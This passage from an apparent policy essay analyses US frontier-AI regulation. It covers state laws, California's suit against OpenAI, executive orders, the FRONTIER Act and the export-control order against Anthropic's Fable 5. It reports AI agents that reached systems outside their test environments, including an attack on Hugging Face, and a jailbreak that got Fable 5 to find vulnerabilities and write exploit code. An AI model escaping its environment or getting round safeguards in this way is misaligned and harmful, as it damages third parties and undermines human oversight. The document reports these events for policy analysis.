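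California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had by then opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued. The complaint, which no court has ruled on, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Bonta blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

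The claims rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Neither was written for AI, and press accounts of the complaint do not mention a claim under SB 53. The older laws may offer more useful remedies than SB 53, which provides for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida's attorney general has gone further, asking for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it accepts third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

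This gives some support to Dickinson's view that general law can deal with new technology. It also shows that waiting for a case to arise delays the legal response. California sued about four months after the attack, and any court order will come later still. By early December 2026 there was no publicly known fine or lawsuit under SB 53 itself, and New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

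### Can transparency lead to stricter law?

Defenders of these laws present them as a first step toward controlling frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that SB 53 is a way out of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey makes the related argument that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

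It is a good argument for not fixing particular tests in a statute, since those tests might be obsolete within a year. It also has some early support. An outside group used a published framework with legal force to compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises and make a specific accusation. Illinois then copied California's template and added audits, so California's modest law did not prevent a stronger one.

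The provisions for verifying compliance are much less developed. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in 2025 that SB 53 offers no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute gives officials no power to inspect a developer's systems. Attorney General Bonta had to subpoena OpenAI, and his complaint reportedly says the company responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some heavily edited correspondence. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

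The official evidence is also slow to arrive. California's first summary of incident reports, with names removed and figures aggregated, is due from January 2027. New York's is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Officials may pass individual reports to legislators sooner, but Illinois decided to require audits before California had published any summary.

California took some steps to tighten oversight after the Hugging Face attack. Two years after vetoing a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. He also signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and OpenAI now wants SB 53 toughened. So evidence can persuade lawmakers to act, as the law's defenders hoped,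 but much of the evidence here came from an incident that SB 53 had not required the company to report.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and must build its capacity for evaluation. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has moved to Anthropic. New York has also begun to build that capacity. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review (2026), six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect.

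## Congress and the White House: voluntary agreements without a statute

Before any state had a law on frontier AI, the federal government briefly required developers to report on their work. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the three states later adopted. Companies also had to report how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests found, but the order gave officials no power to block a release. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence.

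An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so the duty lasted about a year. If the duty had been set by statute, he would have needed Congress to repeal it.

### The campaign against state laws

The argument in Washington then turned to whether states should regulate AI at all. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

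Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. There is no federal law on frontier AI. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act three months after the order, and Illinois followed in July.

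Political pressure worked better in Utah, where Republicans run the legislature. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like California's SB 53, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader, calling the bill "unfixable," and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary and plans to introduce the bill again.

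In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Until Congress passes one, the administration can discourage new state laws but has no statute that overrides them.

### Testing before release, if the developer agrees

The White House became more interested in oversight when new models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, proved very good at finding weaknesses in software. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, which Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes in detail. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to create classified tests of how well a model can hack. The National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

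A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it on 21 May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had urged him to reconsider. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites an unnamed source as saying that some people involved wanted mandatory testing and that Sacks secured both the shorter period and the voluntary terms.

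Unlike the EU's AI Act and the state laws, the order gives the government a chance to test a model itself before release. A warning from experts at the National Security Agency might well persuade a company to wait. But the company decides whether to submit the model and whether to act on the results. The tests concern hacking, so they could miss other dangers. They are also classified, so the public may never learn that a company released a model against advice.

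Trump did not specify what happens to a company that refuses. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think agencies could therefore create their own incentives, for example by building the voluntary standards into government purchasing. A company that wanted federal contracts might then have little choice but to follow them. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported the order's aims but wanted mandatory testing, while Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont objected that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans."

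### The White House Accord

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump now uses for artificial intelligence.)

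*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of them and make sure problems are fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

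The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies and set one. According to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they would put their internal controls in place. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date to review compliance.

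This order is odd because the companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, who may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Two days before the meeting, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had already said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and which standards it would apply (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

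The Accord covers more than the laws in force in one respect, because it applies to training. It therefore plainly covers the tests in which agents broke into other companies' systems, while lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act does. But it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. He has also boasted of the "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power the government already has over them, so fear of angering him might give signatories a reason to keep their promise. That incentive depends on his mood, however, and gives courts no standard to apply.

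The Accord relies above all on internal governance. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the committee decides what to do about them. How much this restrains a company will depend on how independent the committee's members are and whether they can overrule the chief executive.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal for a federal statute is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte's office announced its introduction on 23 July 2026 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill to June because the two legislators had published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence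 Act, on 4 June. They later split the draft into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act contains the part on frontier safety.

The June draft gave companies 15 days to report most serious incidents. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shortens this to 72 hours and sorts developers into three groups with cumulative duties.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
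|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
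| Very large | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Undergo an assessment by a licensed outside body at least every six months |

The bill counts spending as well as revenue, so it would cover some well-funded laboratories that fall below the states' revenue threshold. A laboratory with almost no sales would still be exempt from the heavier duties.

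The bill also requires more of safety frameworks than the state laws do. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. The yearly audit would check whether a large company had followed its framework, as in Illinois. A licensed "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the very large companies' frameworks and safeguards were good enough.

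A model's risk is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a developer expects its model to bring $500 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model could pass. Regulators often weigh costs against benefits, but here the developer has the best data on both and a strong interest in optimistic forecasts, so the verifier would need the confidence to reject its client's estimates. The company chooses its verifier, though the government licenses verifiers and can revoke a licence if a model they passed turns out to be unacceptably risky. Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

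The FRONTIER Act also differs from SB 53 in counting loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. A developer would therefore probably have to report an attack like the July 2026 one on Hugging Face to the Commerce Department within three days.

### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's release, its use inside the company or its further development if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The state laws define catastrophic risk in much the same way, but they don't let any official stop a release because a model is dangerous.

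The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary judgement and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this in an emergency. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable if the danger continued. A court could not review the provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Penalties would reach $10 million per violation for each day it continued, and anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

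This would be a fully binding rule, because an official could stop a release before it happened. A suspension order would also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by retraining the model slightly. Unless the order stated otherwise, it would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output.

The Secretary might not use this power, since issuing an order is optional and the president can dismiss the Secretary. Verifiers would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, so the government would not depend entirely on developers for warnings. But a Secretary who shared Trump's view of regulation could still decline to act on the referral.

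The bill would also bar officials, including the president, from limiting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That could prevent a president from punishing a disfavoured company under the pretext of safety. It could also rule out older tools in these cases, including the export controls that the administration used against Anthropic in June 2026.

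### From a three-year freeze to a federal minimum

The dispute over preemption has changed with each version of the bill. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that this would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the preemption.

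The July bill is narrower, but its preemption has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the clause targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Some later accounts mistakenly apply the three-year limit to this bill, including Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) in September and Fiefia's remarks at a December panel, where he called three years "a lifetime in AI."

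The July text has a practical flaw that neither side has emphasized. Its preemption clause would take effect on enactment, but developers would then have a year to publish a federal safety framework. If courts applied the clause to existing state laws, as its drafters evidently intend, frontier developers could go up to a year without any American law requiring them to have a framework.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption," under which the federal law would set a minimum and states could keep or adopt stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without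 him. The full text had not appeared by the end of November.

Schruers argues for one national standard because different state definitions and requirements make compliance costly, especially for smaller businesses. CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimated that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly through the extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI.

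The argument is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for frontier safety, where only companies that train enormous models have duties and the three states use nearly the same template. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has a better answer to the cost of compliance, which is for Congress to match the strongest state protections. Companies would then have one demanding standard, and states would have less reason to add their own.

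### The midterm elections and the veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Lau and colleagues report at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many may have been thinking about electricity bills and local construction, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers.

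The new Democratic majorities, which take office in January 2027, can pass a bill through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would be 11 votes short in the Senate and 31 short in the House, or 28 short if they won all three seats missing from the House count.

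Only three of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors were Republicans, and one of them, Obernolte, has not endorsed the new version. In 2025, senators of both parties voted 99 to 1 to let states keep regulating AI, but that is easier than agreeing on federal duties for developers.

A frontier statute therefore needs either Trump's signature or many more Republican votes to override his veto. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax," and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. However, he did sign an Accord that does not rule out legislation. Congress could also put the rules into a larger bill that he would find hard to veto. He might still veto it, as he did the annual defence bill in December 2020, though both chambers overrode that veto within ten days.

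### Will Congress pass a law in 2027?

Hopes for a statute rest partly on existing agreement between the two parties. In September, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat in the House, said that both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By November, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. More than two dozen House members have joined a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety. In an earlier Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (cited in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

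State elections may add pressure for a federal statute. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If those states pass their own frontier laws, developers will have more reason to accept federal requirements in return for uniform rules. Some developers already lobby for a national law.

But floor preemption makes that bargain harder. The July bill offered industry and the White House an end to state frontier laws in exchange for audits and a power to suspend models. Trahan's revision keeps the audits and the suspension power but removes most of the limits on state laws. Democrats have little reason to restore those limits now that they have won, and without them Trump has little reason to sign the bill.

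Legislators also disagree about what a federal law should do, so even a party that agrees AI needs regulation can take a long time to choose a bill. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want developers to maintain a "kill switch" that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has been working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

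Congressional procedure adds delay. Obernolte said the June draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, which is why he and Trahan split it up. In September he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, but by late November Trahan was rewriting it. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in January. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

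At the December panel that Keith covered, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive. Their caution seems justified for a law that requires audits and includes a power to suspend models. A narrower law, perhaps one requiring incident reports, has a better chance because it would place little burden on developers and give Trump less to object to.

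Even if Trump signed the July text as early as the end of June 2027, large developers would not need a federal safety framework until the end of June 2028, 67 months after the release of ChatGPT. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first verifier being licensed. If the Commerce Department took its full 180 days to write the licensing rules and then issued a licence immediately, that deadline would fall at the end of 2028. The power to suspend a dangerous model, however, would take effect on the day Trump signed.

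## Existing legal powers: the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its most capable models worldwide, three days after releasing them, in response to a letter from the US Commerce Department. The department relied on powers over exports that Congress had granted in 2018, so it did not need a new law. The case is the strongest counterexample to the claim that law always arrives too late for frontier AI.

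Anthropic launched the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June as two versions of one system. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests.

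Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on Friday 12 June, telling it that it needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model and threatening criminal and civil penalties, The Straits Times reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the ban applied to many people inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. By midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

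### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* sets out. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress did not list the technologies, so the department could apply the section to something that did not exist in 2018. The second, a regulation about military intelligence, lets the department require a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

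The department imposes such a requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that takes effect at once. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, says the department had regularly sent these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department does not have to consult the public first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the department did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, S&P Global (2026) reported. Congress had delegated the power years earlier and one official could use it in an afternoon, so the order avoided most of the stages that make lawmaking slow.

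But the power may not extend to a hosted model, which people use only through servers that the developer or its partners control. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never receives the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

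Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department could argue that a model's answer "releases" its technology to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained. It concedes that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on a great many of its answers. But a skilled engineer can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a release.

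Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the department had a plausible case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he pointed out that the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. This theory could justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably block those answers.

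The ban also didn't match the military-intelligence rule, because it applied to foreigners from everywhere and the rule concerns particular countries. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

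The order therefore meets two of the tests for a binding rule, because the law was in force and the penalties were real, but it is unclear whether the law covered remote access. Anthropic complied within hours anyway, so the order was the constraint that applied in practice, whether or not a judge would have upheld it.

### The notice, the reasons and the dispute

Lutnick wrote that foreign military-intelligence services might obtain the models, but he did not explain what about the models created the risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak," a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later identified the source as a report from researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors and a supplier of its computing power. The researchers had prompted Fable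 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government's side comes mostly from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused because it put a consumer product ahead of safety, and the order was a last resort.

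Anthropic replied that the technique had produced only routine defensive work. In its own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter two days after the order. If the company is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But its tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, so someone else might still get more from the same technique.

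Anthropic seems to have had little warning. A source close to the company said the administration contacted it on the same Friday, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report. The source added that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted. Their letter, Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also cites a clause of the 2018 Act that they read as requiring public notice and interagency consultation before the department controls an emerging technology.

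At the July hearing, Kessler was asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, and "it wasn't based on a phone call." Such assessments, he said, were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an evaluation showing how it reached a different conclusion in June.

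### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after he lifted the rest of the order, when the public regained access.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but it also rejects more harmless programming requests than before. In return for having the order lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances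 changed or the company broke its commitments.

He announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Trump's order of 2 June had made government testing voluntary. Less than a month later, the administration had required approval for one company's model under a different law.

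### The request to OpenAI

On the day Lutnick relaxed the Anthropic order, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, to a small group of customers. The administration had asked it to stagger the release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed customers and received the officials' feedback. The public got the model on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026).

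OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and no known legal order required it. The company objected to making it permanent because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. OpenAI may have agreed partly to stay on good terms with the government while the two worked out a process for later models. But the possibility of an order probably also made the request harder to refuse. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary process.

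### The conditions that made the order work

The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only with a physical chokepoint, such as equipment that inspectors can track by serial number. A hosted model has something similar, because its users depend on servers that the developer can shut off. If Anthropic had published Fable 5 for download, the government could not have retrieved the copies by sending a letter on the third day.

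Anthropic is also an American company, so Lutnick could threaten it with prosecution at home. A company that builds and hosts a model in China has much less reason to obey him, and Kimi K2.7 stayed available throughout. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 through a decision their governments had no part in, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch."

The suspension probably disrupted customers less because Fable 5 was only three days old and they had had little time to build their work around it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for internal tools that called the suspended models, but customers could switch to Anthropic's older models.

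The order's legal purpose was to keep the technology from foreigners, which is only part of making it safe. An American criminal could also misuse a jailbreak, and the order as written would have left him with access. A company that could check its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans without fixing anything. The order also let Anthropic's American staff keep using and training the models, so export law would be a poor tool against a dangerous experiment run by American staff in an American laboratory. It excluded foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that these might include researchers needed to solve the problem.

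Finally, Lutnick had a choice. No law required him to act against Fable 5, and another secretary could ignore a worse model.

### The objection that the power is arbitrary

The same discretion allows an official to punish a company for political reasons. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk," a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

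None of this proves retaliation, and the GPT-5.6 request suggests that officials were worried about powerful hacking models in general. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether it treated Anthropic more harshly than the risk justified. Dean Ball, another former adviser to the administration, described the result as an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules."

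Officials who learn of a serious jailbreak on a Friday have a reasonable case for acting first and explaining later. They cannot spend months writing a rule, and publishing the details could help attackers. That risk justifies withholding some details from the public, but it does not explain why Anthropic, which had to repair the safeguard, received no written evidence with the order.

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay shortly before the order. He would limit it to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those dangers. Under his proposal, an outside party would assess the model, and the law would guard against favouritism. Forecast International's *Echoes of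 Export Control Past* (2026) notes that the government could claim to have partly met this standard, since it acted on a cybersecurity risk reported by an outside company, Amazon. But Amazon's report concerned one technique, and Anthropic had no agreed standard or independent referee to appeal to. The FRONTIER Act would add some of the missing protections, including a hearing and a written finding before any final order.

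Kessler told Congress that the restrictions were a step towards government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). In an August letter, senators were still complaining about the process and its lack of transparency (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They cited OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and insisted that the government could not be passive, but they wanted it to act under rules that companies could know in advance.

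### Consumer protection and liability

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices, whether or not the customer is foreign. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Its investigators can demand documents, but a company can normally keep training and releasing models while it responds.

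A developer that advertises safeguards it does not have may be guilty of deception, so even a voluntary safety promise carries some legal risk. A practice can also be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is harmed by asking a federal judge for an injunction against a company it believes is about to break the law. But the developer would hold most of the evidence the FTC needs to persuade the judge, and an experiment inside a laboratory may not involve consumers at all. After a violation, the FTC can order a company to change its conduct, but it generally cannot seek a fine for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

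Dickinson favours negligence and product-liability suits, which come only after the harm. The prospect of paying damages can still make a company more careful beforehand, especially if its insurer or a large customer insists on precautions. This incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, because the damages can exceed what the company is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), so it could not pay for a catastrophe that cost several trillion dollars.

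Courts can also forbid conduct before it causes harm, which is what Florida's attorney general wants in his case against OpenAI. Unlike Lutnick, he has to convince a judge first. He sued after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. A court can prevent a first attack only if someone outside the laboratory learns of the danger in time to sue.

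## Open-weight releases, which cannot be withdrawn

Lutnick's order against Claude Fable 5 worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. No order can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded its trained parameters, or weights. Publishing weights is therefore the clearest example of an irreversible choice in AI, and developers have done it many times without needing a regulator's permission.

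### Why publication is final

Weights are numbers stored in ordinary files. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model offline, where the developer cannot see or block requests. They can also share the files, so deleting the original does not delete the other copies.

Developers also can't make users of open weights keep safeguards in place. When Anthropic repaired Fable 5, it added a classifier on its own servers to screen requests, and every user got the repair at once. A developer can publish a similar filter with open weights, but users can leave it out.

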